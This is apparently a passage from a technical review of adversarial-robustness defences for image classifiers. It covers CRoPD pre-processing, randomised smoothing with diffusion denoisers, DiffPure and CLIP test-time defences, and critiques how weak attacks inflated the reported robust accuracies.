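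*ARAE* (2020) describes an auto-encoder adversarially trained for novelty detection, which needs no classifier. The auto-encoder learns to rebuild images of one known kind, and a badly rebuilt image counts as novel. The attacks used in training target its internal features. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) found that PGD attacks on the output were much stronger than attacks on those features, for every defence and dataset tested. An auto-encoder trained only against attacks on its features may therefore be less robust than it looks.

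*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* judged pre-processing in general impractical for pretrained encoders because it rarely removes the whole perturbation. However, the methods it tested included simple distortions such as elastic warping.

### How CRoPD works

Liu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) designed CRoPD (Contrastive Robust Preprocessing Defense) to keep the foundation model out of adversarial training. Their theorem about the contrastive loss motivates the method, but the theorem's bound is too loose to predict how well the method works.

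The user starts with a released foundation model, in most of the experiments a ViT-MAE with about 300 million weights. The user then trains an auto-encoder on the images for the downstream task, without labels, to minimise

$$\sum_{x}\Big[\ \|d(e(x))-x\|^2+\lambda\max_{x^{\mathrm{adv}}}\ell\big(e(x^{\mathrm{adv}}),e(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here e is the encoder, d is the decoder and ℓ is the adversarial contrastive loss. Finally, the user passes the labelled images through the trained auto-encoder and the foundation model, and trains a new linear layer on the resulting features. This stage uses only clean images.

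The reconstruction term keeps the rewritten image close to the original, so the foundation model can still recognise it. The contrastive term trains the encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same features as the clean one, so the decoder should produce nearly the same picture from both. The weight λ balances the two terms. With λ = 0, CRoPD is an ordinary auto-encoder trained without attacks.

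For a CIFAR image, the auto-encoder divides the 32 × 32 pixels into 256 patches and hides half of them with a deterministic mask so that the reconstruction is consistent. Eight transformer layers encode the visible patches, and two more rebuild the whole image. A separate projector reduces the encoder's output to 128 numbers for the contrastive loss. The rebuilt image is then enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, the size the foundation model takes as input.

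The auto-encoder has about 18 million weights for small images (6% of the foundation model's total) and 83 million for large ones (28%). The training attacks take one gradient step, with a budget of 8/255 for small images and 4/255 for large ones. That step runs only through the auto-encoder, so it adds little compute, but training on one-step attacks risks catastrophic overfitting, so the tests need stronger attacks.

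### Results on two classes

Liu and colleagues made their most complete comparison on CIFAR-2, which contains only the aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10. They attacked the whole system, computing gradients through the auto-encoder, the foundation model and the final layer. This is a fairer test than attacking the classifier alone. The table shows accuracy in per cent at 8/255. "Plain" is an auto-encoder trained only to reconstruct clean images.

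| Pre-processor | Training of the classifier | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Last layer, clean | 99.5 | 19.1 | 2.1 |
| Plain | Last layer, clean | 99.3 | 22.1 | 7.9 |
| ARAE | Last layer, clean | 99.2 | 36.2 | 70.6 |
| CRoPD, λ = 0.1 | Last layer, clean | 99.0 | 34.7 | 19.5 |
| CRoPD, λ = 1 | Last layer, clean | 96.8 | 77.4 | 87.1 |
| CRoPD, λ = 10 | Last layer, clean | 96.7 | 80.3 | 90.6 |
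| None | Last layer, adversarial | 97.3 | 65.8 | 45.3 |
| CRoPD, λ = 10 | Last layer, adversarial | 96.4 | 87.0 | 93.4 |
| None | Whole model, adversarial | 99.3 | 95.4 | 96.4 |

Under PGD-20, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 more than doubled robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. Raising it from 1 to 10 made much less difference. Training the last layer adversarially raised robust accuracy by another seven points, but each attack step in that training passes through the foundation model, which CRoPD was meant to avoid.

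Adversarial fine-tuning of the whole foundation model did best, with about 96% robust accuracy and almost no loss of clean accuracy. CRoPD with clean training of the last layer was 15 points behind under PGD-20. Telling aeroplanes from cars is also an easy task. A model that always answered "car" would score 50% under any attack, so 80% is less impressive than it would be with ten classes.

### Results on larger tasks

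The next table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-20 and AutoAttack, all with clean training of the last layer. The budget is 4/255 for ImagenetTe, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with about 13,000 images. A dash means the comparison has no AutoAttack result.

| Dataset | No pre-processor | ARAE | CRoPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.6 / 1.2 / 5.1 | 88.0 / 7.7 / 13.4 | 79.3 / 40.3 / 66.1 |
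| ImagenetTe | 96.9 / 21.6 / 1.7 | 93.3 / 53.7 / 34.4 | 83.8 / 54.8 / 60.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.1 / 4.4 / 9.8 | 76.0 / 47.9 / 23.5 | 80.1 / 56.6 / 18.3 |
| SVHN | 99.9 / 30.3 / – | 99.2 / 43.3 / – | 99.8 / 95.2 / – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 67.2 / 7.1 / – | 67.3 / 16.6 / – | 65.8 / 18.7 / – |

On CIFAR-10, CRoPD has a large lead under PGD-20 but lowers clean accuracy by 12 points. Accuracy with the plain auto-encoder was only 5.0% under the same attack, so reconstructing the image isn't enough by itself, even with half of the patches hidden. A ready-made auto-encoder from an image generator reached only 7.7% and lowered clean accuracy to 66.6%.

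The other datasets give weaker support. On ImagenetTe, CRoPD leads ARAE by about one point under PGD-20, which is within the margin of error, and its clean accuracy is more than nine points lower. On Tiny-ImageNet, it leads by two points, which Liu and colleagues describe as a large margin.

They suggest that CRoPD has less of an advantage on CIFAR-100 because the images are small and a hundred classes require the auto-encoder to preserve more detail. They set λ to 0.01 there, compared with 0.2 on ImagenetTe, 1 on SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, and 10 on CIFAR-10. A user with a new dataset would therefore have to search for λ over at least a thousandfold range, training a new auto-encoder for each value.

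### Less data, different data and another backbone

CRoPD needs a fair number of images per class. When Liu and colleagues trained the auto-encoder on smaller fractions of CIFAR-10, it had difficulty learning useful features, and a smaller λ, such as 0.1, worked better. This is a serious limitation for users such as a hospital with a few thousand scans, who most need someone else's pretrained model. In a separate experiment, they varied the quality of the training images using eight synthetic datasets from one diffusion model. All eight imitate CIFAR-10, so the experiment provides little evidence about images of unfamiliar things.

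CRoPD's auto-encoder transferred well from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 but poorly in reverse. When trained on CIFAR-10 and used on CIFAR-100, it had 55.2% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 56.6% for one trained on CIFAR-100. In the other direction, it had 10.8%, about a quarter of the accuracy of one trained on CIFAR-10. CRoPD still beat ARAE, which had 46.0% and 4.7% in the same two tests.

The successful direction is less encouraging than it looks, because the transfer test used only PGD, and CRoPD's accuracy on CIFAR-100 collapsed under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, where the PGD figures look more believable, most of the robustness did not transfer, even though the two datasets are about as similar as any two in the field.

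A pre-processor trained without the foundation model should also work with a different one. Liu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-2 with a backbone they trained using RoCL, Kim and colleagues' adversarial contrastive method. CRoPD at λ = 10 gave 95.2% clean accuracy and 71.6% under PGD-20. When they also trained the last layer adversarially, accuracy under PGD-20 rose to 76.6%, higher than the 71.8% from adversarially fine-tuning the whole backbone.

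But something probably went wrong with this backbone, because it had only 0.7% accuracy under PGD-20 when frozen and used without a pre-processor. Kim and colleagues and Fan and colleagues each got about 40% from RoCL with all ten classes, and two classes should be easier. The experiment therefore shows that CRoPD works in front of a second fragile backbone, but not whether a pre-processor adds anything to a robust one. The table also has identical figures for an adversarially trained last layer on the frozen backbone and for clean fine-tuning of the whole backbone (98.77% clean, 0.21% under PGD-10 and 0.00% under PGD-20), so one row may be a copying error.

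### How much time it saves

Liu and colleagues report these training times in hours on one A100 GPU.

| Dataset | CRoPD auto-encoder | Last layer | Clean fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 19.6 |
| ImagenetTe | 9.6 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 22.3 |

The reported total for CRoPD covers the auto-encoder and the last layer. It is 8.0 hours against 19.6 on CIFAR-100, and 11.3 against 22.3 on ImagenetTe.

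The CIFAR-100 total leaves out 7.3 hours of fine-tuning on clean images. For both CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the foundation model was first fine-tuned this way because its original features did not suit those datasets well enough. Including this step brings the CIFAR-100 total to 15.3 hours, about a fifth less than adversarial fine-tuning takes. A user who would have fine-tuned the model anyway might reasonably leave those hours out. But the foundation model is then no longer frozen, and the user needs access to its weights and enough memory to train it.

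On ImagenetTe, the foundation model did stay frozen, and CRoPD took about half the time of adversarial fine-tuning. That is a useful saving, though a modest one next to the multipliers of eight or more that make adversarial training unattractive. The auto-encoder also has to learn from scratch, over 150 epochs on CIFAR-100 and ImagenetTe and up to 400 on CIFAR-10. If a CIFAR-10 epoch takes as long as a CIFAR-100 epoch, the CIFAR-10 auto-encoder needs about 13 hours. (This is our estimate. CIFAR-10 also used smaller batches, which usually makes an epoch slower.)

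These times are for a single value of λ. Trying four values on CIFAR-100 would take 20 hours for the auto-encoders alone, slightly more than one adversarial fine-tuning run. But the user could keep the auto-encoder when switching to a newer foundation model and retrain only the last layer, whereas adversarial fine-tuning would have to start again.

Liu and colleagues compare CRoPD's accuracy with that of full adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-2, but they report times for CIFAR-100 and ImagenetTe. So we also don't know how much robustness a user gives up to save time on either of those two datasets.

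### PGD and AutoAttack disagree

On CIFAR-10, CRoPD had 40.3% accuracy under PGD-20 and 66.1% under AutoAttack, which is supposed to be the stronger test. If both attacks used the same 10,000 test images, CRoPD misclassified at least 2,574 images under PGD-20 that it classified correctly under AutoAttack. AutoAttack might miss a few such images because plain PGD isn't one of its four attacks, but it should not miss a quarter of the test set if run correctly.

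The fault can't lie only in CRoPD, because accuracy was also higher under AutoAttack than under PGD-20 without a pre-processor. The undefended model's accuracy rose from 1.2% under PGD-20 to 5.1% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and from 4.4% to 9.8% on CIFAR-100. ARAE's accuracy on CIFAR-2 rose from 36.2% to 70.6%.

The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the two possible causes given here are guesses. The two attacks may have scaled the pixel values differently, which would have given AutoAttack a smaller real budget than intended. Or the model may have behaved randomly. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) points out that a PyTorch model accidentally left in training mode keeps switching off random parts of itself (dropout), and that AutoAttack responds to random models only with a warning that is easy to miss.

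On CIFAR-100, by contrast, CRoPD's accuracy fell from 56.6% under PGD-20 to 18.3% under AutoAttack, below ARAE's 23.5% and about level with the plain auto-encoder's 18.5%. By that measure, the contrastive loss added nothing. The PGD figure was already implausible, because the best CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench that Boytsov and colleagues list had 42.7% under AutoAttack, after heavy adversarial training with extra data.

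The paper doesn't explain this drop either, but the clean fine-tuning of the CIFAR-100 backbone may be responsible. On CIFAR-2 with no pre-processor, clean fine-tuning of the whole model raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 19.1% to 64.5%, but accuracy under AutoAttack was only 21.0%. Hua and colleagues, and Nern and colleagues, found that clean fine-tuning usually destroys robustness, so the gain under PGD-20 looks like a failure of the attack. A fine-tuned model can become so confident that the gradient of the ordinary classification loss, which PGD uses to find adversarial examples, almost vanishes. AutoAttack includes a version of PGD with a different loss that largely avoids this problem.

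If that explanation is right, the SVHN results are also suspect, because that backbone was fine-tuned on clean data too. With the plain auto-encoder, trained without attacks, in front of it, the backbone kept 93.4% accuracy under PGD-10 but only 67.8% under PGD-20. Ten more steps lowered accuracy by about 26 points, so PGD-10 clearly stopped too early. There is no AutoAttack result to check CRoPD's 95.2% on SVHN against.

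Any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so it is safest to use the lower of the two figures for each method and dataset. By that measure, CRoPD clearly leads ARAE on the two datasets where the foundation model was actually frozen, with 40.3% against 7.7% on CIFAR-10 and 54.8% against 34.4% on ImagenetTe. On CIFAR-100, CRoPD trails with 18.3% against 23.5%. Even these figures may be too high. CRoPD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell almost eight points from PGD-10 to PGD-20, although both attacks can change a pixel by the same total amount, and there's no reason to think that the decline stops at 20 steps.

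### A similar defence that failed completely

Boytsov and colleagues built a defence that resembles CRoPD and then deliberately broke it. They placed a small denoising network in front of a frozen classifier and trained only the denoiser, using attacks computed through both networks. They trained for at most one epoch, with a learning rate of about one millionth. The table gives accuracy in per cent at 8/255 on samples of 500 images. The plain PGD attack used 50 steps and five restarts.

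| Classifier behind the denoiser | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack | Attack that bypasses the denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91 | 88 | 75 | 1 | 0 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 97 | 96 | 85 | 1 | 0 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 84 | 80 | 59 | 3 | 1 |

In the bypass attack, the attacker uses the gradient of the classifier alone, because the denoiser barely changes the image. The resulting images fool the full system almost every time.

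The denoiser masked gradients almost perfectly, even though it had no rounding or other step that obviously blocks them and included a shortcut connection, which normally helps gradients flow. So an attack on CRoPD may not be able to make good use of its gradients, even though they pass through it from end to end.

Adding the denoiser to an adversarially trained classifier made the overestimate harder to notice. With a classifier trained at 8/255, the system kept 82.6% accuracy under the gradient attacks and 60.8% once Square Attack was added, which might seem believable for a strong defence. Attacks computed on the classifier alone reduced the system's accuracy to 43.6%.

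Unlike this denoiser, CRoPD trains for hundreds of epochs, visibly changes the image, and lowers clean accuracy by 12 to 13 points on CIFAR-10 and ImagenetTe. These differences count in its favour. Genuine robustness usually lowers clean accuracy, because the model has to stop relying on fine details that an attacker can alter. But on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, where CRoPD's accuracy under PGD looks least believable, clean accuracy fell by a point or less, much as it did with the denoiser that masked gradients.

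### Comparison with a small robust network

Liu and colleagues also tested a small encoder-only baseline on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under PGD-10 was 28.1%, compared with 48.0% for CRoPD, so the foundation model seems to add something useful. But instead of using either, a user could adversarially train an ordinary small network on CIFAR-10, without the foundation model.

Boytsov and colleagues did this with standard adversarial training at 8/255. Their ResNet-18 had 65% accuracy on clean images and 42% under plain PGD, and their ResNet-50 had 76% and 53%. Fan and colleagues' ResNet-18, adversarially trained with labels throughout, did better than Boytsov and colleagues' ResNet-18, with 79.9% clean accuracy and 49.9% under PGD-20. CRoPD was no better than Fan and colleagues' model on clean images (79.3%) and almost ten points worse under PGD-20 (40.3%), even though it uses a foundation model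 with 300 million weights.

The small network may not take much longer to train than the CRoPD auto-encoder. Liu and colleagues cite more than 20 hours on an older V100 GPU for adversarially training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and we estimate that the auto-encoder takes at least 13 hours on a faster A100. The small network also needs far less compute for each query.

CRoPD looks better when compared with other ways of defending a large standard backbone. Hua and colleagues got 50.5% under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 by adversarially fine-tuning all of a ViT-B, and 47.7% with adversarial LoRA. CRoPD got a similar 48.0% without any attack steps through the backbone. The comparison is rough because the backbones and attacks differ, but 48.0% would be a good result if it held up under stronger attacks.

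CIFAR-10 is a poor test of a foundation model's benefits, because its 50,000 labelled images are enough to train a small network from scratch. CRoPD would be more useful on a task with few labels and many unlabelled images, where a small network would do badly and the foundation model's features would help more.

### Tests that would settle the matter

The quickest check is to save the CIFAR-10 images that fooled CRoPD under PGD-20 and give them to the exact model that AutoAttack tested. If they still fool it, the AutoAttack run failed to find attacks that exist. If they don't, the two tests differed in model or pixel scaling, or randomness affected the results. Running AutoAttack on the undefended backbone should come first, since the discrepancy also appears there and the cause is easier to find without the auto-encoder.

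Once that is fixed, accuracy after each of AutoAttack's four attacks would be more informative than the combined figure. Boytsov and colleagues found that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, exposed their single-model defences on CIFAR almost completely. They also recommend trying a finite-difference version of PGD, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs. Against their ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18, it was weaker than normal PGD, leaving 53% accuracy instead of 42%. If it were stronger than normal PGD against CRoPD, that would be good evidence of gradient masking. Another sign is accuracy that stays above zero when the attacker can change every pixel by any amount.

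CRoPD also needs to be tested against attacks designed for it. An attacker could compute the gradient at the rebuilt image and apply it to the original as if the auto-encoder had copied its input, which is a form of BPDA. This may work less well than it did on the denoiser, because CRoPD changes images more. A sensible alternative would be to compute attacks on a plain auto-encoder with the same foundation model. Another attack could try to change the rebuilt image while leaving the projector's 128 numbers almost unchanged.

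It is still uncertain how useful CRoPD is, and finding out would require different baselines. On CIFAR-10, a fair baseline would be a ResNet-18 adversarially trained for the same number of GPU-hours. On ImagenetTe, it would be a robust ImageNet backbone from RobustBench with a new last layer, which takes the user very little time. CRoPD would also have to be compared with full adversarial fine-tuning on the datasets for which it reports training times, counting the hours spent searching for λ.

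## Can denoising or other work at inference replace adversarial training?

CRoPD and similar pre-processors still train a small network on attacked images. Some defences use no adversarial training. The user takes an ordinary classifier, often adds an ordinary image generator, and uses extra compute on every image. One family of these defences is provably robust, but only to very small changes to the image. Researchers measure the robustness of the others by attacking them, and stronger attacks have cut several of the published figures by half or more.

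### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g that decides by majority vote. The user makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each copy, and runs them all through f. The class with the most votes wins:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \Pr_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\delta)=c\big]$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If an attacker moves the image by much less than σ, the new distribution of noisy copies overlaps almost entirely with the old one, so the vote can't change much, however badly f behaves on individual copies.

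Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the exact limit in 2019. Suppose f picks the winning class on a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half, and the attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance d. The worst f for the defender has a flat decision boundary at right angles to that move. With this f, the winning share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It stays above one half, so the answer stays the same, as long as d is less than

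$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For example, if σ = 0.25 with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 97.7% of the noisy copies get the label "horse", then $\Phi^{-1}(0.977)$ is about 2 and the certified radius is 0.5. An attacker who moves the image by 0.25 can lower the share for "horse" to 84% at worst. Lowering it to 50% requires a move of at least 0.5.

The proof assumes nothing about f, so it applies to a foundation model of any size and to attacks not yet invented. In practice, the user has to estimate p from a sample and use a lower bound. If all 10,000 noisy copies agree, the bound is about 99.93% (allowing a 0.1% chance of error), and the radius is 3.2σ. This is the largest radius that 10,000 copies can certify, so certifying larger changes requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

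### Off-the-shelf denoisers

Standard classifiers do badly on noisy images. Developers used to solve this by training the classifier on noise, which is unattractive for a large pretrained model. In 2020, Salman and colleagues introduced denoised smoothing, which instead runs each noisy copy of an image through a denoiser before classifying it. They trained their own denoisers and certified 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5.

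*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model. A diffusion model generates images and learns by removing noise from them, so it can already denoise at a wide range of noise levels. It shrinks the image by a factor $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ as it adds noise, where t is the step in its noise schedule. The user only has to find the step at which $(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t=\sigma^2$, rescale the noisy copy by the same factor, and call the denoiser once.

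On ImageNet, they combined a diffusion model of 552 million weights with a standard classifier of 305 million, without changing either. The table gives certified accuracy, which is the percentage of 1,000 images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated.

| Noise σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
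| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros come from the 3.2σ limit. With σ = 0.25, the largest possible radius is 0.8, so nothing can reach 1.0.

The 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 compares with 57% for the best earlier method, including classifiers trained specially for smoothing. At a radius of 3.0, specially trained classifiers still do better, reaching up to 23.4% against 13.1% for denoising. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model starts to invent content under heavy noise and may draw features of the wrong class.

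The same tendency explains why they call the denoiser only once. A diffusion model normally removes noise over hundreds of small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each one. This gives sharper pictures, but some of the detail is made up. A single call gives a blurry picture that is more faithful to the original, and the classifier recognises it more often. A sampler that adds no fresh noise did better still. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.0, it raised a small classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but needed 35 calls per copy.

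Diffusion models also beat custom denoisers because they train on many noise levels. A diffusion model trained only at σ = 0.5 gave 60.1% accuracy at that noise level, compared with 72.3% for one trained on the usual range of levels.

In the result most relevant to fine-tuning, Carlini and colleagues took a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it on denoised images, without any attacks. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 55.7% to 63.8%. The certified accuracy of a larger transformer with extra pretraining data rose from 63.0% to 65.5%. So a user can get certified robustness from ordinary fine-tuning if a good diffusion model exists for their kind of image.

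Denoising uses most of its compute at inference. To certify one ImageNet image, Carlini and colleagues run the denoiser and the classifier once on each of 10,000 noisy copies, for 20,000 model calls in all. On CIFAR-10, they use 100,000 copies. They report that one denoise-and-classify pass on ImageNet takes 1.5 seconds per image on an A100, in batches of 32. At that rate, a certificate would take over four hours. If the 1.5 seconds is for the whole batch, which seems more likely for models of this size, a certificate takes about eight minutes. A user who needs only a prediction, not a certified radius, can take a majority vote over far fewer copies, perhaps ten, but a small sample will sometimes pick a different class than a large one would.

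Using one noise level for every image is also a compromise, since a clear image could tolerate more noise than a difficult one. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) drops the single noise level but still builds its classifiers from diffusion denoisers.

### How small a certified change is

A Euclidean radius of 0.5 is small for an ImageNet image, which has 150,528 pixel values. Spread evenly, it lets the attacker change each value by about a third of 1/255. The usual ImageNet attack can change every value by 4/255, a Euclidean distance of up to 6.1. Covering that attack would take a certified radius about twelve times as large, and even σ = 1.0 can certify a radius of at most 3.2. CIFAR-10 images are smaller, so the mismatch is less extreme. An 8/255 attack there has a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, but at a radius of only 1.0, the best certified accuracy that Carlini and colleagues list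 for any method is 39.8%, and their own method reaches 36.4%.

The 71.1% therefore isn't comparable with the 59.68% that the best leaderboard network of ordinary size achieves at 4/255. The smoothed classifier may resist some attacks beyond its certified radius, but only testing could show that.

Rotating the image, recolouring it or covering part of it with a sticker usually moves it much further than 0.5, so the certificate doesn't cover these changes either. The certificate also guarantees only that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same, not that it is correct.

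### Diffusion purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, gave up the certificate and aimed at the larger budgets that most papers use. Their method, DiffPure, starts by mixing the incoming image $x_a$ with Gaussian noise z:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,z$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The time t* sets the amount of noise, on a scale where 1 means pure noise. Nie and colleagues used 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet, which take about 100 and 150 denoising steps.

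We calculate that, with a common noise schedule, t* = 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 43/255, over five times the attacker's budget of 8/255. That noise should hide the attacker's pattern but leave the outline of a horse visible. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise can only bring the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. But their theorem doesn't give the size of the difference left at t* = 0.1, and more noise also removes more of the horse.

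In its original evaluation, DiffPure gave higher robust accuracy than adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with DiffPure had 89.0% clean accuracy and 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.2% under AutoAttack for the best WideResNet-28-10 adversarially trained without extra data. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy was 40.9% for DiffPure and 37.9% for adversarial training.

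DiffPure also seemed to handle several kinds of attack. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 against per-pixel changes kept 19.2% accuracy under a Euclidean attack and 4.8% under an attack that warps the image, while DiffPure kept 70.9% and 55.0%.

### Later tests with better gradients

A proper attack on DiffPure needs the gradient through all the denoising steps. Nie and colleagues estimated it with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards instead of storing the whole computation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) found that these estimates were poor, and instead directly computed the gradient of a shorter chain that removes the same total noise in fewer steps. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) computed the exact gradient of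 the full chain.

The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each test used the same type of classifier and just over 500 images.

| Tested by | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack on the classifier alone | 89.6% |
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA, treating the purifier as a copy of its input | 81.4% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.6% |
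| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack, shortened chain | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, shortened chain | 46.8% |
| Du and colleagues | APGD, exact gradients | 42.8% |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 43% across the rows, although the defence is practically the same in each and only the attacker's knowledge and the quality of the gradients change.

On ImageNet, Du and colleagues lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 40.9% to 22% with a ResNet-50 and from 44.4% to 34% with a wider network. They tested only 100 images, so each new figure could be off by eight or nine points. Other purifiers lost more accuracy. Lee and Kim lowered the accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, from 75.6% to 24.1% on CIFAR-10, and that of DISCO, which uses no diffusion model, from 47.2% to zero. Du and colleagues also tested a purifier that takes 1,500 small random steps guided by an energy function, and its accuracy fell from 54.9%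 to 6.1%.

Against per-pixel attacks, adversarial training therefore beats DiffPure by more than 20 points on CIFAR-10 with the same type of classifier. DiffPure still does far better than an undefended network, whose accuracy falls to zero, and it needs no training on attacks.

It also held up well against small Euclidean attacks. At a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues measured 77.7% accuracy with exact gradients, close to the 78.6% reported in the original paper and the 78.3% of an adversarially trained network. This budget allows a much smaller change than 8/255 per pixel, and is about the largest for which robustness can be proved with denoised smoothing.

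A purifier's training data also has to include images like those it will clean. Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with diffusion models, each trained on different data. A model trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures gave 37.9% robust accuracy, about the same as one trained on CIFAR-10 alone (35.5%). One trained on pictures of food gave 7.7%. A hospital would thus need a diffusion model trained on scans like its own.

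### Why long chains and randomness mislead attacks

Memory is the most basic obstacle. Ordinary backpropagation stores the network's internal values at every step, which filled the GPU's memory after 150 steps in one test by Du and colleagues. Their solution, gradient checkpointing, stores only the image at each step and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, so memory use stays constant but the run takes about twice as long. Before researchers used checkpointing for purifiers, they mostly relied on approximations.

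BPDA is one such approximation, but it works badly on diffusion purifiers. It assumes that a purifier's output is roughly the same as its input, which is nearly true of JPEG compression or a light blur. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers make large structured changes even to clean images, so BPDA's gradient points in a poor direction. Researchers nevertheless treated BPDA as the strongest practical attack on purifiers for years.

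A long chain can also make a gradient numerically unreliable. The chain rule multiplies the effects of all the steps, so if each of 100 steps shrank the gradient by a tenth, the result would be almost 40,000 times smaller. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient doesn't by itself stop the attack, but rounding errors can then determine which way many pixels move. *DiffAttack* (2023) says standard attacks fail on these defences because of vanishing and exploding gradients, memory use and randomness.

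Randomness causes a different problem, because DiffPure draws new noise every time and a change that fools it once may fail on the next draw. The usual answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over perhaps 20 draws, so every attack step takes 20 times as much computation. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that even this average can mislead an attack, because different draws can require different changes and the average may suit none of them. Their attack concentrates on the draws that are easiest to fool.

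In the original DiffPure paper, Nie and colleagues also tested a deterministic denoising process with the same diffusion model. Its robust accuracy was 39.9%, compared with 70.6% for the random version, and they concluded that randomness makes the defence stronger. But attacks using exact gradients later reduced the random version's robust accuracy to 42.8%, so most of the original difference was probably because the first attack handled randomness poorly.

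Randomness also makes it unclear what counts as a successful attack. Suppose an altered image fools the purifier on 10% of draws. A single-draw test will usually record the image as safe, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attribute diffusion purification's reputation for robustness to inaccurate gradients and single-draw tests, and report that the defence collapses once a test allows for resubmission.

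Testing can also underestimate the robustness of a system that averages many draws, if the tester stops as soon as one draw fails. Du and colleagues rechecked DiffAttack's altered images with 50 draws each and found 61.6% robust accuracy, whereas the original paper had reported 46.9%.

Thorough attacks need a lot of compute even when the purifier takes few steps. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a nine-step purifier, and what we calculate to be 64 images took two days on two A100 GPUs. Worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or nine of the 64 images. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers that clean the web pages AI agents see, with an attack that used exact gradients and averaged over noise. Extending the attack to 180 iterations lowered accuracy by another 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 for another, so the main test had stopped too early for at least one of them. A purifier's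 published robust accuracy may therefore be too high even when the attack uses a suitable method, if it stops too early.

### Test-time defences for CLIP

A newer group of defences protects CLIP with much less work per image. Test-time counterattack (TTC), from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), attacks the incoming image a second time, on the user's behalf. With f for CLIP's image encoder, it looks for

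$$\delta_{\mathrm{ttc}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon_{\mathrm{ca}}}\ \big\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big\|$$

and classifies $x+\delta_{\mathrm{ttc}}$ instead of x. This is the same feature shift that the adversarial sensitivity score measures, now in the hands of the defender. If an attacker has pushed the features to a wrong place, moving them away from it may bring back the right answer. The user needs no labels and no training.

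On a clean image, however, the same move can only do harm, so later methods try to decide when to intervene and how strongly. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) decides based on how far the features drift when the user adds strong noise. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) sets the strength of the correction for each image using the difference between the drift under weak noise and under strong noise. *ATAC* (2025) corrects the image's feature vector rather than the image itself, using altered copies of the image.

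Prompt tuning at test time adjusts CLIP's text prompt separately for each image. The user makes several randomly cropped copies of the image, then adjusts the vectors that represent the phrase "a photo of a" until CLIP's predictions on the copies become confident. R-TPT, a version designed to resist attacks, takes more compute and memory than TTC because every image needs its own small training run.

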